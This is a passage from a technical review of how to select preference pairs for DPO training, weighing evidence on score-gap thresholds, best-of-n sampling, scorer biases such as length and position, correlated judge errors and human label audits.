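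The differences are also small enough for chance to matter. Huang and colleagues separately trained their method on 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs, and the SysBench measure of how many consecutive turns a model gets right was 44.3, 43.5 and 47.0. These scores span 3.5 points with no clear trend, whereas the results for the largest and smallest score gaps were 2.4 points apart on the same measure.

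Two other features of the design could favour large gaps. The training loss uses a wider margin for pairs with larger gaps, but with the published settings this changes a pair's initial weight by only about 5% between a gap of 1 and a gap of 3. Differences between the prompts are a bigger concern. A prompt with two constraints can't produce a gap of 3, so the large-gap set must contain longer lists of constraints. It probably also contains more reversed constraints, because wherever two responses differ, one has broken a constraint.

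In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on general chat data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, on pairs of responses that a 70-billion-parameter judge had graded from 0 to 9, and balanced the number of pairs across groups. Training on pairs with a score gap of 1 gave an average benchmark score 1.29 points lower than training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3. The difference was 3.35 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, but only 0.2 on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user questions.

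Both studies find that pairs with the smallest gaps give a somewhat worse training signal at equal dataset size. Huang and colleagues attribute this to errors by the checker, which are more likely to reverse a pair when the gap is small. That explanation fits the calculation above, but neither study separates the effect of label errors from that of the other differences.

Pairs with a small gap can still be useful, however. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* argues for keeping them and training on them with a different loss. This is compatible with both results, because He and colleagues used plain DPO and Huang and colleagues used a close variant. Which pairs a gap threshold should discard therefore depends partly on how well the training method can use them.

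### The largest gaps

He and colleagues found that models trained on pairs with a gap of 4 or more scored on average 5.42 points lower than models trained on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3, and 11.8 points lower on ArenaHard. Their average was also lower than that of models trained on pairs with a gap of 1, even though those pairs should contain far more label errors. The researchers suggest that very large gaps make the task too easy and lead to overfitting. They report consistent results with another judge and another source of prompts.

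Because the groups were the same size, a shortage of data can't explain the drop. The prompts might. He and colleagues found in a separate experiment that prompts whose responses receive similar scores make better training data, and they counted a variance of up to 1.5 across five responses as low. But five responses that include a gap of 4 must have a variance of at least 1.6. The smallest possible value occurs when the other three responses lie exactly halfway between the two extremes:

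$$\frac{2^2 + 2^2 + 0 + 0 + 0}{5} = 1.6$$

With a gap of 3, the variance can be as low as 0.9 (or about 1.0 with whole-number scores). Pairs with gaps of 4 or more therefore tend to come from the prompts that gave worse results in the other experiment, so the harm could come from the gap, the prompts or both.

The origin of the responses might matter even more. Half of the responses came from the model in training and half from other models. He and colleagues also compared an even mixture with a dataset in which every chosen response came from another model and every rejected one from the model in training. The average score over three benchmarks fell from 29.39 to 15.88. With the roles reversed, it was 23.37. If the pairs with the largest gaps often combined a chosen response from a stronger outside model with a rejected one from the model in training, they would partly reproduce the worst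 of these arrangements. He and colleagues kept the distribution of gaps the same when they varied the sources, but they don't describe controlling for the sources when they varied the gap.

The choice of gap also mattered less in the complete pipeline. With 14,000 pairs at every step, selecting moderate gaps raised the average score by 0.45 points, from 42.15 to 42.60. Also requiring high absolute scores raised it by another 1.36 points. An ordinary dataset probably contains few gaps of 4 or more, so removing them helps less than one might expect from the comparison of separate groups.

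*COIG-P*, whose AlignBench scores rose up to a minimum gap of 2.0 and then fell, also favours a middle range, but the evidence is weaker. Each stricter threshold left fewer pairs, and the researchers describe no controls of equal size. The decline beyond 2.0 could simply reflect a lack of data. The rise is more informative, because the model improved even though it had fewer pairs. (If training on the full set was already excessive, though, cutting the number of updates could have helped by itself.)

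LossDiff-IRM, a method for selecting preference data presented at ICLR 2026, also favours a middle range. Tsai and colleagues' margin sweep is harder to interpret. The win rate hardly changed as they removed most of the pairs, but they had no random subset of the same size for comparison. The result could mean that neither the gap nor the amount of data mattered, or that better pairs made up for the loss of data.

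### Better chosen responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that larger gaps help mainly because the chosen responses in those pairs tend to be better. They started from the same 8-billion-parameter model as He and colleagues but scored responses with a reward model. For each prompt, drawn from UltraFeedback or Open Assistant 2, they labelled five responses as best, high, medium, low and worst. This let them vary the rejected response while keeping the chosen one fixed, or the reverse. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7% before preference training.

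| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

Replacing a low-quality chosen response with the best one gained 10.7 points on UltraFeedback, while widening the gap by replacing a high-quality rejected response with the worst one gained only 2.9. On both datasets, pairing the best response as chosen with a high-quality one as rejected also beat pairing a high-quality response with the worst one, although best and high are neighbouring quality levels.

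Still, the gap had some effect. On UltraFeedback, the win rate rose at every step as the rejected response got worse (33.6%, 34.2%, 34.5%, 36.5%), and so did the scores on two of the other four benchmarks. The gain is small, and Pan and colleagues say that performance showed no steady trend as they varied the rejected response, but the results don't support treating that response as irrelevant.

In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues built datasets with large or small gaps and with high or low chosen quality. Higher-quality chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when gaps were similar, and larger gaps raised it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. In the second comparison, the chosen responses in the large-gap sets also scored higher, by 0.58 in one case and 1.44 in the other, although the paper describes chosen quality as constant.

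The first comparison, in which the win rate rose by 2.3 to 4.0 points with each extra point of chosen quality, allows a rough correction. At that rate, the better chosen responses would account for 1.4 to 2.3 points of the 4.6-point gain and all of the 3.0-point gain. This agrees fairly well with the results from the sets in which Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses identical. In those sets, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. These are averages over three seeds, but with no reported spread, a difference of 0.8 could easily be chance.

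He and colleagues used a different scorer and also found that higher-quality chosen responses make better training pairs. When they controlled for the distribution of score gaps, pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 outperformed those whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points on average.

Pan and colleagues also tried leaving out the rejected responses. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the best UltraFeedback responses gave a win rate of 35.8%, almost as high as the 36.5% from DPO with the widest gap. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 18.7% and 20.9%. In these datasets, imitating good examples was enough to get most of the improvement, without any comparison between responses. This depends on having examples much better than the model's own responses. Many of these came from other models, and imitation helps less when a model writes both responses itself.

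The source of the rejected responses made more difference than the gap. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy, with rejected responses written by the model in training, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, although the average score of the chosen responses stayed the same. With low-quality chosen responses, the same change raised the win rate by only 1.9 points. One could not tell from a log of score gaps what made these rejected responses more useful.

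For someone building a dataset with the general rule, these results are a reason to raise the floor $F$ on the chosen response before raising the minimum gap $\delta$. Both changes shrink the dataset, but a higher floor selects directly for the quality of the chosen response, which seems to matter more than the gap. The floor still relies on the scorer, and Pan and colleagues defined quality by a reward model's scores.

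### The best and worst of many samples

Many pipelines set no minimum gap and instead pair the highest- and lowest-scoring of $n$ responses sampled for each prompt. The choice of $n$ then indirectly controls the gap, because the highest and lowest scores tend to move apart as $n$ grows. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap is 2.3 standard deviations at $n = 5$, 3.7 at $n = 20$ and 5.5 at $n = 200$.

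This happens even if the scorer ignores the text and returns random numbers. A builder who goes from 5 samples to 200 would see the mean gap more than double and might take this for a stronger signal. A result from Pan and colleagues shows what DPO could learn from such data. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

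$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

A random scorer is equally likely to pick any response as the best or the worst, so $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the same and their ratio is 1. The best possible model is then the reference model. Training on a finite dataset would still change the model, but only by fitting noise in the sample. The formula doesn't include the score gap, so the best possible model is the same whether the gap is 2.3 or 5.5 standard deviations.

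With a useful scorer, more samples should bring better chosen responses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, they did not bring better models. The researchers trained two base models and two instruction-tuned ones, from the Llama and Mistral families, on best–worst pairs from growing numbers of samples. Each prompt supplied one pair, so the size of the dataset stayed fixed. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, next to the gap that a normal distribution would give:

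| Samples per prompt | Expected gap (standard deviations) | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 5.9 | 42.0% |

To find the cause, the researchers took seven points in each prompt's reward distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean $\mu$, and the responses closest to one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ above and below it. They paired these in every possible way to make 21 datasets, then trained four models on each, producing 84 trained models. The best results usually came from pairing a chosen response near $\mu + 2\sigma$ with a rejected one near $\mu - 2\sigma$.

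They repeated part of this for Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. The rows below all use the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and differ only in the rejected response. The expected gaps are again calculated for normally distributed scores.

| Rejected response | Expected gap (standard deviations) | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 5.9 | 42.0% |
| Near $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 5.0 | 49.1% |
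| Near $\mu - \sigma$ | 4.0 | 48.3% |
| Near $\mu$ | 3.0 | 48.2% |
| Near $\mu + \sigma$ | 2.0 | 42.3% |
| Near $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 1.0 | 28.4% |

This is the cleanest evidence that a mid-sized gap works best, because every row has the same prompts, chosen responses and number of pairs. The smallest gap gave by far the lowest win rate, though it was still better than the 23.75% the model scored without preference training. Between 3 and 5 standard deviations, the size of the gap made almost no difference. The win rate then dropped by 7 points when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one.

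That drop is hard to explain by the size of the gap alone. Moving the rejected response from $\mu$ to $\mu - 2\sigma$ widens the gap by two standard deviations without hurting performance, but moving it from there to the minimum lowers performance by 7 points while widening the gap by only about one more standard deviation. Something about the lowest-scoring response itself seems to cause the drop.

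*Finding the Sweet Spot* offers a theoretical explanation, in which the reward gap grows with $n$ until the DPO loss flattens and little signal remains. But the plain DPO loss does not include the reward model's scores, so the argument must also assume that extreme pairs are easier for the model to tell apart and that it therefore learns to separate them early. The training curves are consistent with this, since the best–worst pairs reached the lowest loss. If the lowest-scoring of 400 responses is often garbled or off-topic, the model may learn mainly to avoid errors it rarely makes.

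Scorer errors could have the same effect. *Mining or Synthesis?* makes an argument about false positives, which here are bad responses that the scorer rates highly. Suppose that 1% of responses have a feature that earns them an undeserved top score. At least one such response will appear for 5% of prompts with 5 samples and for 87% with 200, and the scorer will pick it as the best. A larger $n$ therefore makes rare errors much more likely to enter the dataset, while also making the gap look more decisive. This happens only if the scorer occasionally makes large errors. With the normally distributed errors of the earlier calculation, a larger gap would only make the label more reliable.

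However, the results in *Finding the Sweet Spot* don't suggest that false positives are the main problem. With the rejected response near $\mu - 2\sigma$, choosing the highest-scoring response worked almost as well as choosing one near $\mu + 2\sigma$ (49.1% against 50.7%). With the minimum as the rejected response, it worked better (42.0% against 39.4%). If the highest-scoring responses had often been bad, avoiding them should have helped in both cases. False negatives are a more likely explanation. A good response that the scorer badly underrates is likely to end up at the bottom, and training would then push the model away from it. Reading a few hundred of the lowest-scoring responses would show whether they are mostly garbled or mostly underrated.

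The paper's remedy is to use the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all $n$ as the chosen one. With this method, performance generally improved as $n$ increased to 200, apart from a slight drop at the end for one model. The paper describes the lowest of five as a proxy for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but for normally distributed scores it lies on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. This discrepancy probably does no harm, since the results changed little between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and $\mu$.

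The researchers also tested rejected responses near $\mu - 3\sigma$ and $\mu - 4\sigma$ and found little difference from using the minimum. With 200 samples, the lowest score is expected at about $\mu - 2.7\sigma$, so all three rules would often pick the same response. The test therefore can't show how far below $\mu - 2\sigma$ the rejected response can score before training suffers. The general rule sets a maximum score for the rejected response but no minimum, and a builder who samples hundreds of responses may need both.

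### When the results move in opposite directions

Changing the threshold can also improve one result while worsening another. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization* (June 2026), average accuracy and country-specific accuracy move substantially in opposite directions across thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90, although the paper calls its method robust over that range.

"Robust" could mean here that the method beats its baseline at every threshold. The threshold would still matter, because a builder who cares about one of the two measures would get a noticeably better or worse model depending on the setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average accuracy falls from 70% to 62% as the threshold changes while country-specific accuracy rises from 50% to 58%, and that the baseline scores 60% and 48%. The method is then ahead on both measures throughout, and it would be fair to claim that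 it works at any threshold.

The word could also refer to a combined score. In the invented example, the mean of the two accuracies is 60% at both ends of the range, so a plot of the mean could be flat. That flatness would reflect the equal weighting of the two measures more than the method. If country-specific accuracy counted three times as much as average accuracy, the combined score would rise from 55% to 59%.

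A threshold that trades general accuracy for local accuracy may be a useful control in a method meant to be steerable, but the builder has to choose its value and justify the choice. A single threshold for all countries could also suit some better than others, so the results for each country matter as well as their average. The sweep would support a stronger claim if a tolerance for each measure were set in advance.

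### Which disagreements the designs explain

The studies differ in what they kept fixed while they varied the gap:

| Study | Number of pairs | Prompts | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Same | Can differ | Meets every constraint at every gap |
| He and colleagues | Same | Can differ | Can differ |
| Pan and colleagues, with the best response as chosen | Probably the same, one per prompt | Same | Same |
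| *Finding the Sweet Spot*, with the maximum as chosen | Same, one per prompt | Same | Same |
| *COIG-P* | Falls as the threshold rises | Can differ | Can differ |

The studies conflict partly because they label gaps differently. Huang and colleagues put a gap of 3 in their largest group, while He and colleagues call it moderate. The numbers aren't comparable anyway, because one scale counts constraints and the other counts a judge's grades. Both studies find that a gap of 1 is worse than a gap of about 2. Huang and colleagues group all gaps of 3 or more together, so they could easily have missed a decline among the largest gaps.

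The number of samples probably explains why Pan and colleagues found a small benefit from using the worst response as the rejected one, while *Finding the Sweet Spot* found serious harm. The worst of 400 responses is an extreme case, whereas the worst of five is usually just a poor answer. When *Finding the Sweet Spot* used the lowest-scoring of five responses, the harm disappeared.

The two studies also differ on small gaps. Pairing the best response with a nearly equal one lowered performance by at most 3 points in Pan and colleagues' study but by about 20 in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. A likely reason is that the responses came from different sources. When the chosen responses come from better models, a model can improve by imitating them, even if the rejected ones are nearly as good. When the model wrote both responses itself, it has much less to imitate and must learn mostly from the contrast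 between them. A gap threshold taken from a dataset of outside responses may therefore not suit a model's own samples.

The decline in *COIG-P* remains unexplained because the amount of data fell along with the scores. The 5.42-point penalty that He and colleagues found for gaps of 4 or more is also unexplained. Pan and colleagues trained the same base model and found no such penalty for their widest gaps, but the two studies used different scorers, prompts and response sources, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

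## How bias terms and scorer errors can survive a stable sweep

Because a sweep leaves the scores alone, every setting inherits the scorer's errors. A stricter threshold can even select for them more strongly.

### An error that grows with the gap

Suppose a scorer's number for a response is its quality plus an undeserved bonus for length:

$$s = q + cL$$

The score gap between two responses is then $\Delta q + c\,\Delta L$, and a threshold applies only to the sum. Suppose the scorer adds one point per 100 words. In one pair, the better response leads by 2 quality points and both are equally long, so the gap is 2. In another, one response is worse by 1 quality point but 400 words longer, so it wins by 3. A minimum gap of 2 keeps both pairs. Raising it to 3 drops the correctly ranked pair and keeps the misranked one.

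Suppose the quality difference $\Delta q$ and the length difference $\Delta L$ are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and $c = 0.5$. In a pair with gap $d$, the winner's expected lead is $d/(1+c^2) = 0.8d$ in quality and $cd/(1+c^2) = 0.4d$ in length.

| Gap | Expected quality lead | Expected length lead | Longer response wins | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% | 96% |
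| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 91% | over 99.9% |

With an unbiased scorer, the longer response would win half the time. Here, a stricter threshold makes the labels more accurate but also makes length a better predictor of the label. Length accounts for a fifth of the average gap at every threshold, so no threshold removes its effect. In real data, length may account for a larger share of the largest gaps, because grades stop at 10 while answers can keep getting longer.

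One crude control is to select pairs by length alone. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that the longest 10% of pairs were better training data than a random sample but clearly worse than pairs selected by reward gap. Gap selection therefore did more than pick long texts. But a pair can be long because both responses are long, so this control doesn't measure how often the longer response was preferred.

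In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to remove the effect of length before selecting pairs. They subtract $\rho\,\Delta L$ from the reward gap, where $\rho$ is a penalty per unit of length, both when they train the reward model and when they use it. In theory, the first subtraction can cancel the second. Training fits the gap *after* subtraction to the preference labels, including any preference for length in those labels. A flexible model can therefore learn a raw gap that is larger by $\rho\,\Delta L$, which makes the corrected gap the same as ordinary training would give. Subtracting only after ordinary training would avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues also balance the training examples between longer and shorter winners, which could still help.

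### Sweeping a designer's bias term

A builder who suspects a scorer error may add a bias term to counter it. That term needs its own sweep, which should cover negative values, zero and positive values. The earlier example, in which a bonus of 0.2 barely changed the pair count, assumed a neutral scorer. Suppose instead that formatted and plain responses are equally good but the scorer overrates formatted ones by 0.5 on average. The score difference again has a standard deviation of 1, and the minimum gap is 1.0.

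| Bias term for formatted responses | Pairs kept per 10,000 | Formatted response wins |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 3,753 | 18% |
| −0.5 | 3,173 | 50% |
| −0.25 | 3,322 | 68% |
| 0 | 3,753 | 82% |
| +0.5 | 5,228 | 96% |

The program keeps the same number of pairs with a bias term of −1.0 as with none, and by symmetry the mean adjusted gap is also the same. But formatted responses win 18% of the pairs in one case and 82% in the other. A sweep over only positive values would miss the balanced setting.

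The share of winners can also mislead if the builder pools too many types of response. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models on pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Leading models scored the anti-stereotypical version higher for race and religion but the stereotypical one higher for gender and profession, so the errors cancelled and the overall bias was near zero. A builder should track the winners separately for each response type and subject.

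A non-zero bias term is justified if it corrects an error that the builder has measured. If the same content scores 0.5 higher with bullet points, a term of −0.5 for formatted responses is reasonable, and the difference should shrink to about zero on a fresh sample. But the builder should first try rewording the scorer's prompt. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests, the reward model INF-ORM-70B ranked 39% of everyday moral contrasts correctly with one template and 99.6% with a prompt that stated the task. No bias term could have corrected those rankings as well as the better prompt did. Reward models also have no common scale, so a term measured for one doesn't carry over to another.

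A bias term can easily overcorrect. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer. If half of the 0.5 advantage in the example reflected useful detail, the right term would be −0.25, and formatted responses should still win 68% of the pairs. A constant term also corrects only the average error. If the scorer overrates bullet points by 1 on factual questions and not at all on coding questions, a term of −0.5 leaves them overrated by 0.5 on factual questions and underrated by 0.5 on coding questions.

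The other legitimate reason for adding a bias term is policy. A developer may want short answers even if readers like long ones, and no measurement can show that choice to be wrong. But the developer should state the choice and report how many labels the bias term reverses.

### A judge that favours the first answer

Position bias is another error that a threshold sweep leaves in place. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, write the chance that a judge prefers the response in the first position as

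$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(\gamma x + \beta)$$

Here $x$ is the quality of the first response minus that of the second, $\gamma$ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and $\beta$ is a position intercept, which acts like a bias term that nobody chose. A positive $\beta$ favours the first position. The full model also has terms for length and for responses from the judge's own model family.

The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results. A response with a quality lead of $x$ then wins with an average probability of

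$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\gamma x + \beta) + \sigma(\gamma x - \beta)\big]$$

For equally good responses, $m(0) = \frac{1}{2}[\sigma(\beta) + \sigma(-\beta)] = \frac{1}{2}$, so the preference for one position is gone. But the average also responds less to quality. The slope of $m$ at $x = 0$ is $\gamma\,\sigma(\beta)\,\sigma(-\beta)$, while an unbiased judge has a slope of $\gamma/4$. The ratio of the two is

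$$4\,\sigma(\beta)\,\sigma(-\beta) = 1 - D^2, \qquad D = 2\sigma(\beta) - 1$$

where $D$ is the chance of picking the first of two equally good responses minus the chance of picking the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has $D = 0.8$, and averaging leaves it with an apparent sensitivity of only 36% of the true value.

Suppose such a judge has $\gamma = 1$ and one response is better than the other by 1. An unbiased judge would prefer the better response 73% of the time. The biased judge prefers it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, which averages to 60%. A threshold of 70% on the average preference would keep the pair with the unbiased judge and drop it with the biased one, although both have the same underlying sensitivity. With a panel of judges, a pair therefore needs a larger quality difference to pass the same threshold with some judges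 than with others.

Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 judgements from four datasets. On one dataset, they could calculate the loss of sensitivity for 15 judges, and it closely matched $1 - D^2$. Averaging both orders left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of its position-adjusted sensitivity, but the median judge kept 93%, so the problem is serious for only some judges. The position adjustment did not help DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which picked the first response in more than 99% of matched comparisons and still had an estimated sensitivity of zero on held-out questions. It may be unable to tell good responses from bad ones, at least in this format.

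The adjustment also depends on a log of which response the judge saw first. The program erases that information if it rewrites every record to list the winner first.

Some errors stay hidden no matter how many judgements the builder collects. Liu and colleagues give an example with two model families, each with one candidate and one judge. Both judges might pick each candidate half the time because the candidates are equally good. The votes would be identical if one candidate were better by 1, but its own family's judge underrated it by 1 and the rival family's judge overrated its own candidate by 1. A judge from a third family could distinguish the two cases.

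### When one model always supplies the winner

Some builders use no scorer. They take the chosen response from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model in the same family, assuming that the larger model usually writes better answers. This method has no score threshold to sweep, and new samples from the same two models will repeat whatever is wrong with the first samples.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how this creates shortcuts. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as headings. Suppose that it appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected ones. Someone who identifies the chosen response by its headings alone, and tosses a coin if both responses have them or neither does, will be right with probability

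$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If headings are more common in rejected responses, the guesser picks the response without them. When one model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, the guesser is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower its accuracy, because both shares are properties of the models. An overall average can also hide the shortcut. If the larger model uses headings more often than the smaller one in maths and less often in coding, their overall shares may match while headings still predict the label well within each subject.

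In the datasets that Curci and colleagues built, Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, and Gemma 2 27B's was longer than Gemma 2 9B's in 87%. The larger OLMo 2 models did not write longer responses than the smaller one. But a classifier that saw only formatting, not length, still separated chosen from rejected maths answers for one OLMo 2 pair, with an AUROC of 83%. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so guessing gives 50%.) For another pair of models, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, the AUROC was 100%.

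Models trained on single-pair data learned to rank the pairs about 27 percentage points more accurately than models trained on the original dataset, but improved less on benchmarks. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points on average from the original data and lost 0.1 from the single-pair datasets. However, the original dataset had both many generators and a judge to rank their responses. In a separate test, Curci and colleagues used nine generators without a judge, ranking the generators by benchmark results. The average gain was higher than with single pairs for three of the four trained models (2.00 points instead of 0.82 for Gemma 2 2B) and slightly lower for the fourth. This suggests that a variety of generators helps, though not enough to match the judged data. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the formatting differences and retrain, so the evidence that formatting caused the damage is indirect.

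A scorer can recreate this arrangement by accident if one model in the pool wins most comparisons, as may have happened in He and colleagues' pairs with the largest gaps. The log should therefore record which model wrote each response, and the sweep results should include each model's share of winners and losers.

### Asking a second scorer

A second scorer reveals little if its errors overlap with the first one's. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap on pairs with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten judges: five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar\rho$, was 0.21, and the panel's effective size was

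$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} \approx 3.5$$

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

If a builder labels pairs with one judge that is 92% accurate, 8% of the labels are wrong. The table shows what happens when the builder keeps only the pairs on which a second judge agrees. Its figures are calculated from accuracies and correlations close to those that Hossain and colleagues report.

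| Second judge | Error correlation | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, independent errors | 0 | 85% | 0.8% |
| 92% accurate, like another frontier model | 0.56 | 94% | 5.1% |
| 66% accurate, like an open-weight model | 0.07 | 65% | 5.5% |

With the measured correlation between the judges' errors, most of the wrong labels remain after the second judge's check, which would be extremely useful if the errors were independent. Filtering with a weaker judge whose errors are almost unrelated to the first judge's works no better and discards a third of the data, because most of the weaker judge's disagreements are its own mistakes. Hossain and colleagues find that mixing strong and weak judges raises the effective size of a panel, but this doesn't make a weak judge a good filter. They recommend using a small trusted set to measure shared errors, which seems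 the right first step.

Switching to another kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two "decision models" with language-model judges. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training data, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but its data aren't enough to distinguish between them.

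The overlap also depends on which model wrote the responses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own provider, because they accept wrong answers that they would also have given. A builder who mixes responses from several models should check the judge's error rate for each model.

### Edits that change only the style

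A more direct test is to change the style of a response, keep its content, and score it again. *DynaCF* (2026) does this by rewriting the chosen response to neutralise features such as formatting, wordiness or tone. The prompt and the rejected response stay the same. If $m$ is the original score gap and $m^{\text{cf}}$ the gap after the rewrite, the test records

$$\Delta = |m - m^{\text{cf}}|, \qquad F = 1 \text{ if } m^{\text{cf}} < 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

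With a minimum gap of 2, a pair whose gap falls from 3 to 1.2 had passed only because of its style. If the gap falls to −0.5, then $F = 1$, which means style had determined the label.

To set a bias term, the builder needs the signed difference rather than the absolute one, because the average signed difference estimates how much the scorer overrates the style. The responses used for this estimate are better drawn from all the candidates than from the winners, which the scorer is most likely to have overrated. *DynaCF* gives a pair a sensitivity of zero if it has no valid rewrite, which makes an untested pair look perfectly robust. An audit should count such pairs as missing.

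*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns that an edit aimed at one attribute may inadvertently change others. For example, a model that turns a bulleted list into prose might also shorten it or drop a fact. The pronoun swaps that Ghazaryan and Dönmez use to test for gender bias largely avoid this, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. For broader edits, a useful control is to have the same model paraphrase the response without changing its style. If the paraphrase changes the score as much as the style edit did, the rewriting itself may be responsible for the style edit's effect.

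### The attribution ratio

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, compare two scores for each response. They start from an explicit criterion, such as citing the correct law, and generate questions where it should matter. One judge sees the criterion and scores how well a response meets it. A blind judge, which doesn't see the criterion, scores overall quality. Both use a scale from 1 to 10, and the median of three scores counts. If $\Delta_A$ is the chosen response's lead on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ its lead in overall quality, the attribution ratio is

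$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. The rule keeps pairs with a ratio of at least 0.6. If the chosen response leads by 2 on the criterion and by 5 overall, the ratio is 0.4 and the pair fails, because the overall difference probably has other causes. If it leads by 4 on the criterion and 2 overall, the ratio is 1 and the pair passes.

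Wang and colleagues varied the filter's cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 in a medical setting. The trained model scored between 45.30 and 45.50 on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, compared with 44.62 without the filter. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences could be noise.

The sweep also changes less than it seems to. The medians are whole numbers, and the other rules require a criterion score above 7 for the chosen response and below 7 for the rejected one, so $\Delta_A$ is at least 2. The rules also limit $\Delta_B$ to between 1 and 5. A cut-off of 0.6 can therefore remove only three combinations of $(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)$: (2, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 5). The last has a ratio of exactly 0.6 before the formula adds $\varepsilon$, which pushes it just below the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.4 removes one combination, and 0.8 removes six. If few pairs have those combinations,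 the three settings produce nearly the same dataset.

Both judges are the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with different prompts, and an error they share can raise the ratio. Suppose the chosen response's true lead is 1 point on the criterion and 2 points overall, a ratio of 0.5. If the model scores that response 2 points too high under both prompts, perhaps because it is longer, the leads become 3 and 4, and the error lets the pair pass by raising the ratio to 0.75.

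Wang and colleagues replaced the blind judge with three models from other companies on 50 pairs. The new ratios had rank correlations of 0.83–0.84 with the originals, and all three judges reproduced the top 30% exactly. But the criterion scores still came from DeepSeek-V3.2, so half of the input to each ratio was unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that the check does not establish independence. The ratio seems useful for selecting data, because removing it lowered a model's score on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench from 35.00 to 31.33 in single runs. It is weaker evidence that the criterion, rather than a shared error, explains the preference.

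### Human labels, sampled by gap

Human raters can catch errors that all the models share, but their time is expensive, so the builder can have them check a sample. To draw it, the builder can group the candidate pairs by score gap, include a group from below the threshold, and take about 100 pairs from each group. The raters should see each pair in random order, without the scores, and be allowed to call a tie. If 80% of the labels in a group are right, 100 pairs give a margin of error of about 8 points, which is enough to tell whether accuracy rises substantially with the gap. An estimate for the whole dataset must weight each group by its actual share of the pairs.

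Splitting each group by the suspected shortcut also helps. In the length example at the start of this section, a shorter response can win only if its quality lead exceeds the score gap, so every wrong label is in a pair that the longer response won. At a gap of 1, about 5.5% of those pairs have the wrong label, a pattern that would not be visible from the overall accuracy of 96%.

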